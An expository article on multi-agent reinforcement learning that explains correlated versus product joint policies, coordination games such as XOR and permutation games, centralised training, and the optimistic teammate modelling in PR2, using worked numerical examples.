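# Correlated joint policies in multi-agent reinforcement learning and what they assume about teammates

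## Agents, joint policies and independent choice

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error to act in a shared environment. An agent is anything that takes in observations and picks actions, such as a robot, a traffic signal or a unit in a video game. It follows a policy, a rule that gives each available action a probability, and training adjusts the policy to increase a numerical reward. An agent's reward usually depends on what the others do at the same moment, but most algorithms still have each agent choose independently in any given situation. In correlated methods, an agent's choice also depends on what its teammates do, or on what it predicts they will do, which can help the team as long as the teammates behave as expected.

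A simple example can show most of the ideas. Two robots are in a room with a left door and a right door, each wide enough for only one robot, and both have to get out. Each robot picks a door at the same instant as the other. If they pick different doors, both leave and the team scores 1. If they pick the same door, they collide and the team scores 0. The attempt ends either way.

### Markov games

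The usual mathematical model is the Markov game. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) defines it by a set of agents, a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a transition function, a reward function for each agent and a discount factor. A state s is a full description of the situation, here the positions of both robots. The agents' actions together form a joint action, a = (a₁, a₂). The transition function P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of moving to state s′ when the agents take joint action a in state s, and each agent's reward function gives its expected reward for that joint action in that state. "Markov" means that these functions depend only on the current state and joint action, not on how the agents got there.

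Littman (1994), in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proposed Markov games as a model for learning agents and studied the case of two agents with directly opposed goals. Albrecht's *Common Inaccuracies in Multi-Agent RL Research* traces the model to the stochastic games that Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, and game theorists mostly still call them stochastic games.

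An agent's return is the discounted sum of its rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9 and the robots first take three steps to cross the floor, a reward of 1 for a clean exit adds 0.9³, or about 0.73, to the return measured from the start.

When all agents receive the same reward, the game is fully cooperative. The door robots play such a game, since both lose one point if they collide. In other games, one agent's gain is another's loss, or the agents' interests only partly overlap.

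Real robots rarely see the whole state. The standard model for a team with a shared reward and partial views is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) describes it in detail. Each agent receives its own observation at every step and must choose its action based on its history, which is what it has seen and done so far. If robot 1's camera covers only the left half of the room, robot 1 may have to remember where it last saw robot 2. Partial views make the problem much harder. A single agent that sees everything can find its optimal policy in time polynomial in the size of the problem, whereas solving a finite-horizon Dec-POMDP takes, in effect, doubly exponential time in the worst case. The formulas below use the state s to keep the notation simple. Under partial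 observation, each agent's own history replaces s.

### Values, best responses and equilibria

The Q-function gives the value of an action. In a game, it has to take the whole joint action as input, so Q(s, a₁, a₂) is the expected return if the agents take actions a₁ and a₂ in state s and then follow their policies. At the doors, Q(s, left, right) and Q(s, right, left) are both 1, and the two collisions have value 0.

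The value of each door to robot 1 therefore depends on what robot 2 does. If robot 2 goes left with probability 0.8, robot 1's expected return is 0.8 for going right and 0.2 for going left. A best response is a policy that maximises an agent's expected return while the other agents' policies stay fixed, so robot 1's best response here is to go right every time, not just 80 per cent of the time.

This dependence makes "each agent maximises its return" an incomplete statement of the goal. Albrecht complains that papers often stop there, although nobody can tell whether one agent's policy is a solution without knowing the others'. The usual repair is to define the goal over all the policies at once. A set of policies is a Nash equilibrium if each is a best response to the rest, so that no agent can do better by changing its policy alone:

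πᵢ ∈ argmax over π′ᵢ of E[Rᵢ | π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ], for every agent i,

where Rᵢ is agent i's return and π₋ᵢ stands for the policies of all the others.

The room has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, the robots always take different doors and the team scores 1. In the third, each robot chooses its door by tossing a fair coin. They collide half the time, but neither robot can raise the team's expected score by changing only its own policy, because either door gives an expected score of one half when the other robot chooses at random. An equilibrium can therefore be a poor result for the team even when all the agents have the same goal.

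Learning agents seldom play exact best responses. They need to try actions that look inferior, and the values they hold are only estimates. A common compromise is the softmax policy, in which the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value divided by a temperature τ:

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/τ) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)/τ), with the sum over all actions b.

With the earlier values of 0.8 for the right door and 0.2 for the left, robot 1 goes right about 65 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1, and about 95 per cent at 0.2. As the temperature falls towards zero, the policy approaches the best response. At very high temperatures, it approaches choosing each door with equal probability. Neural-network policies often use the same formula with learned scores in place of Q. *Aggregate in the Advantage, Not the Ratio* (Zhao and Li, 2026) calls softmax the standard parameterisation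 and notes that it gives every action a probability above zero.

This literature often uses two measures of probability distributions. The entropy of a policy, −Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s), measures how spread out its choices are. It is zero for a robot that always takes the same door and one bit for a robot that chooses between two doors by tossing a fair coin. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two distributions p and q, Σ p(a) log(p(a)/q(a)), measures how far p departs from q and is zero only when the two are identical.

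### The joint policy and its product form

A joint policy π(a₁, a₂ | s) is a probability distribution over the actions of all the agents together. For the robots it consists of four numbers that add up to 1, one for each pair of doors. Nothing in the definition requires the robots to choose separately. A product policy adds that requirement:

π(a₁, a₂ | s) = π₁(a₁ | s) · π₂(a₂ | s).

If robot 1 goes left with probability 0.9 and robot 2 with probability 0.2, the product rule gives the probabilities of all four pairs of actions. The pair (left, right) has probability 0.72 and (right, left) has 0.02, so the robots leave by different doors 74 per cent of the time. Given the state, robot 2 goes left with probability 0.2 whichever door robot 1 takes. Wen, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic Recursive Reasoning for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, call this product form the non-correlated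 factorisation of the joint policy.

In a product policy, the agents' choices only have to be independent given the state. Suppose the robots have learned that one goes left and the other right when a lamp in the room is lit, and that they swap directions when it is dark. Their choices look perfectly correlated to a visitor who cannot see the lamp. But the lamp is part of the state, and given whether it is lit, each robot's choice is independent of the other's, so this is still a product policy. Zhao and Li make the same point about trained teams, where agents that sample their actions separately can still act in correlated ways because they share observations and learned from a common reward.

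The product form is popular first because it takes far fewer numbers to store. With n agents and k actions each, a table over joint actions has kⁿ entries for every state, while separate policies need only n·k. Ten robots with five actions each have 9,765,625 joint actions, but their separate policies need only 50 numbers per state. Albrecht points out that adding agents causes this growth when each one brings its own body and controls, but not when the agents divide up a fixed set of controls, a distinction that papers often miss. A power plant with 1,000 control variables of k settings each has k¹⁰⁰⁰ joint actions whether one agent runs it or fifty do, so dividing the variables among several agents is a way to split an existing problem into smaller pieces.

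The other reason is practical. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2018), in *QMIX*, point out that partial observation and limits on communication often force agents to use policies that rely only on local information. A robot that cannot receive messages from its partner has to pick a door by itself, so it cannot use a policy that needs the partner's current choice as an input.

Restricting agents to product policies also doesn't lower the best return they can achieve in a Dec-POMDP. Amato notes that a Dec-POMDP always has an optimal joint policy that is deterministic, and every deterministic joint policy is a product policy. For example, "robot 1 left, robot 2 right" never fails. But no product policy can give both clean exits a positive probability while giving both collisions zero probability. Correlated policies can, and their advantage comes from this.

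### Learning together, acting apart

Agents that must act alone can still learn together. Developers often train a team in a simulator, where the learning algorithm has access to every agent's history, the joint action and perhaps the true state. Training gives each agent a policy that takes only its own history as input. This is centralised training with decentralised execution, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as the dominant approach to cooperative problems. It is a design principle rather than a single algorithm, and Amato remarks that nobody seems to have defined it formally.

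Most comparisons use MAPPO and QMIX to represent the approach. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu and colleagues, 2021) presents MAPPO (multi-agent proximal policy optimisation), which trains policies that act on local observations, using a value function that takes in global information only during training. QMIX, from Rashid and colleagues, learns a separate value for each agent's own actions and mixes these into a team value that never falls when one of them rises. Agents who each pick their own best-valued action therefore also pick the best-valued joint action. Both methods produce product policies. MAPPO remains in wide use, according to *Rethinking Ratio-Based Trust Regions for Policy Optimization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wijesundara, Baisero and colleagues, 2026).

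Independent choice differs from independent learning, in which each agent runs a single-agent algorithm and treats the others as part of the environment. As an independent learner, robot 1 keeps only two values, one per door, and each is an average over whatever robot 2 did in the data. If robot 2 goes right 70 per cent of the time early in training, the left door looks worth 0.7. If robot 2 later switches to going left 70 per cent of the time, the left door's true value drops to 0.3, although the room has not changed. Researchers call this problem non-stationarity. A learner that keeps the joint Q-function avoids it here, because the four pairs of doors keep their values of 1 and 0 however robot 2 behaves, and only the weights used to average them change. Wen and colleagues make the same distinction between agents with a product policy, which still optimise a return that depends on everyone's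 policy, and independent learners, whose objectives each contain only the learner's own policy.

The benefit of central information is less clear than the approach's popularity suggests. Yu and colleagues compared MAPPO with IPPO, a version whose value function uses only local information. On combat tasks in the video game StarCraft II, the two scored about the same on most maps. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own, the gap widened with team size. With two players, MAPPO averaged 23.89 points out of 25 and IPPO averaged 24.00, compared with 23.04 and 20.75 with five players. The comparison probably understates how much full independence would hurt performance, because agents of the same type shared a single network in both versions, which is itself a form of central training.

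Theoretical work agrees with the StarCraft results. Amato reports that, under mild assumptions, central and local value functions give the same policy updates on average, so in practice they differ in how easy they are to learn. A central value function keeps up better when teammates change their policies, but it makes individual updates noisier. Wijesundara and colleagues trace specific failures of MAPPO to that noise. An action that is useful for coordination can look bad because a teammate was exploring at the time, and the update then lowers its probability.

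Central training does not remove every limit of separate choice either. Rashid and colleagues acknowledge that QMIX cannot represent a team value in which one agent's best action depends on what another does at the same time step, as it does with the two doors. If robot 1's own value for left is at least as high as its value for right, the mixing rule forces the value of (left, left), a collision, to be at least as high as that of (right, left), a clean exit. If robot 1 ranks right higher, the same problem arises with (right, right) and (left, right). When all four pairs occur equally often in training, one of the closest fits available gives 1 to a single clean exit and one third to everything else. The robots would then exit without colliding, but the other clean exit would be valued the same as a collision. An equally close fit gives two thirds to each clean exit and to one of the collisions.

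## What correlation adds to a team's behaviour

A joint policy is correlated when it differs from the product of its own parts. Let π₁(a₁ | s) be the total probability that robot 1 takes action a₁ in state s, which is the sum of π(a₁, a₂ | s) over every action a₂, and let π₂(a₂ | s) be the matching total for robot 2. The joint policy is correlated if, for at least one state and one pair of actions,

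π(a₁, a₂ | s) ≠ π₁(a₁ | s) · π₂(a₂ | s).

When a joint policy is correlated, an observer who already knows the state and the policy can still learn something about robot 2's door by watching robot 1. The KL divergence of the joint policy from the product of its marginals measures how much. It is zero for every product policy. It is one bit for robots that split their exits evenly between (left, right) and (right, left), because robot 2 is equally likely to use either door until the observer sees which one robot 1 takes. It is also zero for robots that always leave by (left, right). They coordinate perfectly, but the observer already knows which door each will use.

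Whether a policy counts as correlated depends on what the state includes. The robots that took their cue from a lamp had a product policy because the lamp was part of the state. Suppose instead that the lamp flickers at random and affects neither the doors nor the reward, so the designer leaves it out of the state. The same behaviour is now correlated given the state, and it has the form

π(a₁, a₂ | s) = Σ P(h) · π₁(a₁ | s, h) · π₂(a₂ | s, h), with the sum over all signals h,

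where h is what the lamp shows. *Multi-Agent Coordination via Support-Preserving Distillation* (2026) proves that a public random signal of this kind can reproduce the even split between the two clean exits exactly, although each agent acts alone and they exchange no observations, actions or messages. Bernstein, Amato and colleagues (2014), in *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, call the source of the signal a correlation device, and point out that a designer could draw all the random numbers in advance and give every agent a copy.

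Jain, Weihs and colleagues (2020) get the same effect from a shared random seed in *A Cordial Sync* and describe the gain in terms of matrices. The joint policy of two agents is a matrix of probabilities, with a row for each action of agent 1 and a column for each action of agent 2. The matrix of a product policy always has rank one, meaning every row is a multiple of the same row. A shared signal that selects among m product policies allows a rank of up to m. The even split between the exits has rank two, so one shared random bit is enough.

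Agents' actions can also become correlated when one agent sees what another has chosen. By the chain rule of probability, any joint policy equals π₁(a₁ | s) · π₂(a₂ | s, a₁), so if robot 2 can see which door robot 1 chose, the pair can carry out any joint policy. A visible action can also reveal what a teammate has observed, which a random signal cannot do.

### The XOR and permutation games

Researchers call the two-door problem the XOR game, after the logical operation that is true when its two inputs differ. If robot 1 goes left with probability p and robot 2 with probability q, a product policy scores

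p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q.

Suppose two robots each exit left or right, and collide if they choose the same side. Under a product policy, where each robot chooses independently, they are certain to avoid a collision only if one always goes left and the other always goes right. If either robot tosses a fair coin, the probability of avoiding a collision is 0.5. A product policy that uses both safe pairs (left-right and right-left) must also risk both collisions, because the product of the two collision probabilities equals the product of the two safe-pair probabilities. A correlated policy can divide its exits between the safe pairs in any proportion and never cause a collision.

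*Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) extends this to a permutation game with n agents and n actions. The team scores 1 if all agents choose different actions and 0 otherwise, so n! of the nⁿ joint actions are optimal. With four agents, 24 of 256 are optimal. Agents that all choose uniformly at random score on average 0.5 in a team of two, about 0.09 in a team of four and less than 0.0004 in a team of ten.

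A product policy that always succeeds in this game has to be deterministic. If two agents both gave the same action a positive probability, they would sometimes both take it, so no two agents can have an action in common. Since there are only as many actions as agents, each agent has exactly one, and the policy's entropy is 0. A correlated policy can instead have the agents choose in turn, each picking at random from the actions nobody has taken yet. All n! successful outcomes are then equally likely, and the entropy is log n!, the highest possible for a policy that never fails, or about 4.6 bits for four agents. If there are more actions than agents, a product policy can also be random and still always succeed. With three doors, for example, robot 1 can toss a coin between two of them while robot 2 always uses the third.

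Fu and colleagues trained both kinds of policy on the four-agent game. Agents with separate policies always settled on only one of the 24 solutions, while autoregressive policies, in which each agent sees the choices of those before it, produced all 24. The separate policies also had to differ from one another. Two robots that run the same policy on the same input each go left with probability α, so their expected score is 2α(1 − α), which is at most 0.5. Giving each agent its own network, or adding an identity number to its input, removes that limit.

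In 2022, Fu and colleagues presented communicating actions as the extra assumption that lets a team cover every solution. That assumption now looks stronger than necessary, since a shared random signal also works, and Jain and colleagues had already used one in 2020. Autoregressive policies also need an order in which the agents act. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) proves that when identical agents must agree on that order by generating and sharing random bits, they succeed exactly as often as they would at the generalised XOR game itself. The order breaks the tie between the agents, so someone has to supply it or the agents have to find it by chance.

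*Action-Graph Policies* (2026) examines how closely product policies can match a target distribution in a game where each of N agents either acts or waits. The target is an even mix of the N joint actions in which exactly one agent acts, and every product policy has a positive KL divergence from it. In the closest product policy, each agent acts with probability 1/N, so exactly one agent acts half the time in a team of two, but only about 37 per cent of the time in a very large team. This difference in distribution need not reduce the reward, because the team could score just as well as the target by having only agent 1 act every time.

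### Why correlation cannot raise the best score

Amato observes that there is always an optimal joint policy that is a product policy. This has a short proof when all the agents see the state and share one reward. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Submodular Trajectory Rewards* (Zolfimoselo, Geroliminis and Kamgarpour, 2026) gives the proof for tasks with a fixed number of steps. If the reward depends on earlier events, the state s below includes the team's history.

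1. Imagine a planner that picks the whole joint action a from any distribution q(a | s), correlated or not.
2. At the last step, the expected return is Σ q(a | s) Q(s, a), a weighted average of the values of the joint actions. An average never exceeds its largest term, so the planner loses nothing by always choosing one best joint action, a*(s).
3. At the step before, the planner already knows how it will act afterwards, so the values Q(s, a) are again fixed numbers and the same reasoning applies. Working back to the start gives a deterministic joint policy that no correlated policy can beat.
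4. The joint action a*(s) is a list with one entry per agent. Let each agent take its own entry in state s. Together, the agents choose a*(s) with probability 1, and since each agent's rule uses only the state, this is a product policy.

In the XOR game, for example, either clean exit already scores 1 every time, so mixing the two adds nothing.

By similar reasoning, a shared random signal cannot raise the best expected return a team can achieve when agents see only part of the state, as long as each can remember its own history. The team's expected return is an average over the sequences the signal might produce. At least one sequence gives a return no lower than that average, and the agents can act as if they had seen that sequence.

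Fu and colleagues' findings in larger tasks fit this result. In their Bridge game, two agents start at opposite ends of a bridge that only one can cross at a time, so one has to wait. Separate policies reached the optimal score of −0.48, while a policy shared by both agents scored −0.64 and QMIX scored −1.18. Autoregressive training made behaviour more varied. When both agents stood at the ends of the bridge, the entropy of the autoregressive policy was 0.74, compared with 0.01 for separate policies. In StarCraft, autoregressive training produced a tactic that the other policy-gradient methods never found, in which two marines took turns shooting so that the enemy kept changing direction and never reached either of them. But it learned more slowly, especially in large teams. They recommended agent-specific product policies for high rewards and autoregressive ones for diverse behaviour. In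 a companion article, *Why do policy gradient methods work so well in cooperative MARL?* (2022), Fu, Yu and colleagues also reported that product policies with identity numbers matched or beat two strong value-based methods at Hanabi.

The proof assumes that every agent can act on all the information the planner uses, that nobody outside the team reacts to its policy, and that the team can find the optimum. Correlation can improve results when any of these assumptions is false.

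### Limited memory and private information

Bernstein and colleagues give an example with two states, two agents and two actions, A and B. In state 1, the pair (A, A) earns a reward of R and moves the game to state 2, where (B, B) earns R and moves it back. In either state, any other pair earns −R. The agents cannot tell the states apart and have no memory, so they must choose actions with the same probabilities at every step.

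If both agents toss fair coins, they choose the right pair a quarter of the time and earn R/4 − 3R/4 = −R/2 per step on average. No other memoryless product policy does better from both starting states. A correlated policy that plays (A, A) half the time and (B, B) half the time chooses the right pair with probability one half and averages 0 per step. With R = 10 and a discount factor of 0.9, the expected returns are −50 for the coin tosses and 0 for the correlated policy, and the gap grows without limit as R increases.

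The proof does not apply here because the best deterministic plan alternates between (A, A) and (B, B), and an agent without memory cannot tell which comes next. If each agent can remember one bit and the game starts in a known state, the pair can follow that plan and earn R at every step, for a return of 100. In this example, one bit of memory per agent improves the return more than correlation does. Bernstein and colleagues prove that, for a given initial state, some finite amount of extra memory can always replace a correlation device, but they do not establish how much is needed.

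When agents have private information, however, an agent can gain from seeing a teammate's action even if everyone has perfect memory. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, describes two rescuers looking for a victim who is equally likely to be behind a left or a right door. Each rescuer gets a private signal that is correct 80 per cent of the time, then enters a door. The team scores 10 if both choose the right door, −10 if both choose the wrong one and −20 if they choose different doors. If both follow their own signals, the expected score is −0.4. They do better by ignoring the signals and agreeing on a fixed door, which scores 0 on average. A planner that sees both signals averages 6.

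A shared coin cannot close that gap, because the rescuers can already do as well without one. But if rescuer 2 waits to see which door rescuer 1 enters and then copies, they never split up, and they are right whenever rescuer 1's signal is right. Their expected score is then 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6, the same as the planner's. The gain depends on rescuer 1 following the signal. If rescuer 1 chose a door at random, copying would score 0. The gain also depends heavily on the penalty for splitting up. Garrido-Merchán shows that if a split scores −2 instead of −20, the rescuers get 5.36 by following their own signals. Copying would then add only 0.64.

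### An opponent who knows the policy

Correlation also helps a team that faces an opponent. Jain and colleagues consider two agents who play rock-paper-scissors as a team against an adversary. The team loses if the two agents choose different actions. If they match, the usual rules apply, and the team scores 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. The adversary sees the team's joint policy before choosing, but not the actions the team will draw from it.

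The best correlated policy plays each of the three matching pairs with probability one third and has an expected score of 0 against any reply. Agents who choose separately will sometimes mismatch if they randomise, but a deterministic policy scores −1 because the adversary can predict it and always has a winning reply. Their best policy is for both to play rock with probability 2 − √2 (about 0.586) and scissors otherwise. They then mismatch about 49 per cent of the time and have an expected score of 5 − 4√2 (about −0.657), which is hardly better than the −0.667 they would get by choosing uniformly at random.

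The averaging argument fails because the adversary chooses its reply after seeing the probabilities. For each of the three replies, the team's score is a weighted average over joint actions. The adversary picks the reply with the lowest average, and spreading probability over several joint actions can raise that minimum. A team that correlates its choices through a shared seed has to keep the seed secret, because an adversary that knew it could predict the joint action and choose its reply accordingly.

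Game theorists measure this benefit with the "price of uncorrelation", which *Team-maxmin equilibrium* (2016) defines as the payoff a team can guarantee with correlation divided by the payoff it can guarantee without it. If a loss counts as 0, a tie as one half and a win as 1, the correlated team in rock-paper-scissors guarantees 0.5 and the uncorrelated team about 0.17, so the ratio is about 2.9. In other games, the ratio can grow without limit or be exactly 1, so correlation can help a team that faces an opponent but doesn't always do so.

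In games with several moves, what the team can share during play also matters. *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games* (2017) compares a correlation device, which only coordinates the teammates' plans, with a communication device, which also collects their observations. A spy who watches the adversary's moves does not help a team with a correlation device, but can help a team with a communication device, which can use the spy's report. The definition of the communication device case requires teammates to report their information truthfully. *Correlated vs. Uncorrelated Randomness in Adversarial Congestion Team Games* (2023) notes that such distinctions between kinds of correlation disappear in single-round games.

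*Tree Search for Simultaneous Move Games via Equilibrium Approximation* (2024) similarly distinguishes cooperative from competitive tasks. Treating players as independent does little harm in a cooperative task, where the search only has to find one good joint action, but it makes a team easier to exploit in a competitive task.

### Finding a good policy

*Context-Aware Bayesian Network Actor-Critic Methods for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) answers the deterministic-optimum argument by pointing out that agents may never learn a good product policy, even if one exists. Gradient ascent, which improves a policy in small steps, can stop at a Nash equilibrium far from optimal when it searches only among product policies.

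Fu and colleagues prove that separate policies can reach one of the two optimal pairs in the XOR game by gradient learning. The coin-tossing equilibrium is unstable, because if robot 1 starts to lean left, robot 2 does better by going right, which gives robot 1 more reason to go left. Having several equally good solutions therefore doesn't necessarily prevent separate policies from learning one of them.

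A penalty for failed coordination can keep agents that choose independently from reaching the best joint choice. In a game from Garrido-Merchán, each of two agents chooses 0 or 1. The team scores 0 if both choose 0, K if both choose 1 and −P if they differ. Both choosing 0 is an equilibrium, however large K is. Suppose K and P are both 10 and agent 2 chooses 1 with probability q. Agent 1 then expects 10q − 10(1 − q) from choosing 1 and −10q from choosing 0, so 1 is the better choice only if q is above one third. If both agents have settled on 0 and try 1 only occasionally, each loses points on average by choosing 1 and goes back to 0. But if agent 2 can see agent 1's choice and has learned to match it, agent 1 gets 10 from choosing 1 and 0 from choosing 0, so it switches to 1.

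Ding, Tang and Jing (2025), in *Action Dependency Graphs for Globally Optimal Coordinated Reinforcement Learning*, work through a similar case with three agents in a line, where only neighbours affect each other's payoffs. The team scores 1.2 if all three choose 1 and 2 if all three choose 0. Independent agents can get stuck at 1.2, since none of them gains by switching alone. If agent 2 copies agent 1 and agent 3 copies agent 2, agent 1 can raise the team's score by switching to 0, because the others will follow. The dependence helps the agents find the optimum, but the final policy is a product policy with no correlation, since every agent always chooses 0.

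Whether correlation helps a team escape a poor joint policy depends on which agents see which others' choices. If agent 2 sees both neighbours and chooses 1 only when both of them do, the team can still be stuck at 1.2, because agent 3 does not respond when agent 1 switches. Ding and colleagues prove that a team cannot get stuck this way if the joint value is a sum of terms that each involve one pair of agents, and if the agents choose in order, each seeing the choice of every earlier agent that shares a payoff term with it or with any later agent. In a line, each agent needs to see only the one before it. Fu and colleagues had treated autoregressive policies mainly as a source of variety. This result gives a reason to make some agents' choices depend on others' even when only reward matters, often with far fewer links than a full autoregressive policy has.

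Chen and Zhang prove that gradient ascent reaches the optimum if every agent sees all earlier choices and the team keeps reaching every combination of state and earlier actions with positive probability. This guarantee is weaker in practice because a team that settles on one joint action no longer meets the second condition. In Chen and Zhang's tests on a small coordination game with exact gradients, fully correlated policies scored higher than product policies but still missed the optimum, and they were the slowest to converge. Other methods address the same problem without correlation. Garrido-Merchán lists several, including lenient learning, in which agents discount bad results that a teammate's mistakes may have caused.

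Correlation can also help early in learning, while the agents are still trying actions at random. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tests two agents on a chain of positions that leads to an end state. The agents learned much faster when restricted to coordinated policies, apparently because each agent's random choices added less noise to the other's value estimates.

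Jain and colleagues studied a larger version of the problem, in a simulated home where two agents carry a piece of furniture together. Each agent has 13 actions, and only 16 of the 169 pairs are compatible, or about 9.5 per cent. With three agents, the share falls to 2.1 per cent, so agents that explore independently waste most of their attempts. The researchers combined a shared random seed with a training loss that favours compatible actions. Two agents then completed 58 per cent of test tasks, 25 percentage points more than with an earlier method that sampled each agent's action separately. The two methods differ in both policy and training loss, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of correlation. With three agents, the new method completed 23 per cent of tasks and separate sampling completed none. However, the correlated agents trained for 300,000 episodes, while the researchers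 stopped training the separately sampled agents after 100,000 because they had made no progress.

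## Policies that condition on a prediction of the others' actions

A shared random signal or a visible action gives an agent information about what its teammate will do. An agent with neither has to predict, so it learns a teammate model, which assigns a probability to each action the others might take, and chooses its own action based on those probabilities. The best-known methods of this kind are PR2, ROMMEO and CoDAIL, from 2019 and 2020. PR2 derives its predictions from the agent's own reward, CoDAIL learns them from how the others act, and ROMMEO combines the two sources. The source matters most when a teammate's actions don't suit the agent.

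### Two ways to split a joint policy

Let aᵢ be agent i's action and a₋ᵢ the actions of everyone else. The chain rule of probability splits any joint policy in two ways, both exact:

π(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ | s) = π(aᵢ | s) · π(a₋ᵢ | s, aᵢ)

π(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ | s) = π(a₋ᵢ | s) · π(aᵢ | s, a₋ᵢ)

In the upper line, agent i chooses and the others respond, and the lower line reverses this order. Suppose the two robots leave by (left, right) 60 per cent of the time and by (right, left) 40 per cent. We get the same joint policy whether robot 1 goes left with probability 0.6 and robot 2 takes the other door, or robot 2 goes right with probability 0.6 and robot 1 takes the other door.

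PR2 uses the upper line. To act, agent i needs only π(aᵢ | s), and during training a model of the others' responses shows which of its actions lead to good results. ROMMEO and CoDAIL use the lower line, which leaves agent i with a conditional policy whose input it can't see. It fills the gap with a teammate model ρ(a₋ᵢ | s) and averages over the predictions:

π(aᵢ | s) = Σ ρ(a₋ᵢ | s) · π(aᵢ | s, a₋ᵢ), with the sum over all a₋ᵢ.

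Drawing one predicted action from ρ and responding to it gives the same probabilities.

Conditioning on a prediction of the others' actions doesn't correlate the agents' actions when the team runs. Suppose two robots need to take different doors, and each predicts the other's choice by drawing left or right with equal probability, then takes the opposite door. The two predictions are independent, so the robots collide half the time. Without a shared signal, agents that each act on their own predictions follow a product policy given the state. The conditional parts of PR2, ROMMEO and CoDAIL affect what the agents learn, and the "correlated policies" in this literature are mostly correlated in that sense.

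Averaging over responses can also be worse than a best response. When robot 2 goes left 80 per cent of the time, robot 1's best response is to always go right, and the team succeeds 80 per cent of the time. If robot 1 instead draws a prediction and takes the opposite door, it goes right 80 per cent of the time, and the team succeeds 68 per cent of the time.

### How PR2 learns

Wen and colleagues proposed probabilistic recursive reasoning (PR2) as an alternative to the product form. Each agent estimates how the others would respond to each of its possible actions, and training makes the actions expected to draw good responses more likely. The reasoning is recursive because each agent models how the others take it into account. Wen and colleagues stop at one level of recursion, citing psychological evidence that people average one or two.

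The usual policy gradient for a product policy scores each action aᵢ by its average value over what the others do, Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) Qᵢ(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ). PR2 changes the weights in that average:

∇ηᵢ = E[∇ log πᵢ(aᵢ | s) · Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s, aᵢ) Qᵢ(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)],

where ηᵢ is agent i's expected return and the outer average runs over states and agent i's own actions. If robot 2 has been going left 70 per cent of the time, the usual gradient values the left door at 0.3 and the right door at 0.7 for robot 1. If robot 2 would always take whichever door robot 1 leaves free, PR2 values both doors at 1.

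Agent i does not know the others' true responses, so it uses a learned model ρ(a₋ᵢ | s, aᵢ) instead. Wen and colleagues show that the gradient stays exact if the agent multiplies every Q-value by the ratio π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s, aᵢ) / ρ(a₋ᵢ | s, aᵢ). The agent can't compute this ratio without knowing the others' policies, and the practical algorithms leave it out. Any error in the model therefore directly affects the policy.

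When all agents act at once, a teammate can't respond to an action it hasn't seen, so its true response probabilities at any single step don't depend on aᵢ. PR2's response model makes more sense as a forecast of how the others will adapt during training if agent i starts to favour a certain action.

Wen and colleagues give a version for small problems, PR2-Q, and a neural-network version for continuous actions, PR2-AC. In both, each agent can see the states and past joint actions, but not the other agents' rewards or policies. At each step, a PR2-Q agent computes its response model, uses it to average the Q-values for each of its own actions, and draws an action from the softmax of those averages. It then updates its Q-values from the reward it receives.

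### Where the optimistic belief comes from

PR2 derives its response model using variational inference, which approximates an unknown distribution with the closest one from a chosen family.

1. Treat reward as if it were evidence of probability. A sequence of states and joint actions gets a probability proportional to the chance of its state transitions multiplied by exp(Σ rᵢ), where rᵢ is agent i's reward at each step. Sequences that pay agent i more therefore count as more likely.
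2. Write down the sequences that agent i expects. They have the same state transitions, but the actions come from πᵢ(aᵢ | s) · ρ(a₋ᵢ | s, aᵢ).
3. Choose ρ to minimise the KL divergence of the distribution in step 2 from the one in step 1. The transitions cancel, and what remains is to maximise agent i's expected reward plus the entropies of ρ and πᵢ.
4. Fix s and aᵢ, and replace the reward with Qᵢ so that it covers later steps too. The model must now maximise Σ ρ(a₋ᵢ) Qᵢ(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − Σ ρ(a₋ᵢ) log ρ(a₋ᵢ), with probabilities that add up to 1. Setting the derivative to zero makes log ρ(a₋ᵢ) equal to Qᵢ(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) plus a constant.

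The result is a softmax at temperature 1:

ρ(a₋ᵢ | s, aᵢ) = exp(Qᵢ(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)) / Σ exp(Qᵢ(s, aᵢ, b)), with the sum over all the others' possible actions b.

The derivation uses agent i's own Q-function, not the others' rewards or the frequencies of their past actions. The model therefore predicts that the others will probably do whatever is best for agent i. Wen, Yang and Wang (2019) make this assumption explicit in *Modelling Bounded Rationality in Multi-Agent Interactions by Generalized Recursive Reasoning*, which introduces PR2's successor GR2. They write that in cooperative games the agent "believes his opponent will act in his interest". They defend this as reasonable when everyone works for a shared reward, and add that it does not mean the agent controls the others.

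PR2 defines a type of opponent in advance when its model always predicts a softmax of the agent's own values. Wen and colleagues wrote in the original PR2 paper that the method does not need to do this, and criticised earlier algorithms for requiring opponents to play fixed strategies or head for a Nash equilibrium. Their appendix includes an alternative for small problems that does avoid defining a type, in which the agent counts how often each response has followed each of its own actions.

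For example, suppose agent i can take a risky action, which gives a reward of 4 if its teammate helps and 0 if not, or a safe action, which gives 2 either way. PR2's model assigns a probability of e⁴/(e⁴ + 1), or about 0.98, to the teammate helping after the risky action, so the estimated value of that action is 3.93. If the teammate actually helps 30 per cent of the time, the true value is 1.2 and agent i should take the safe action.

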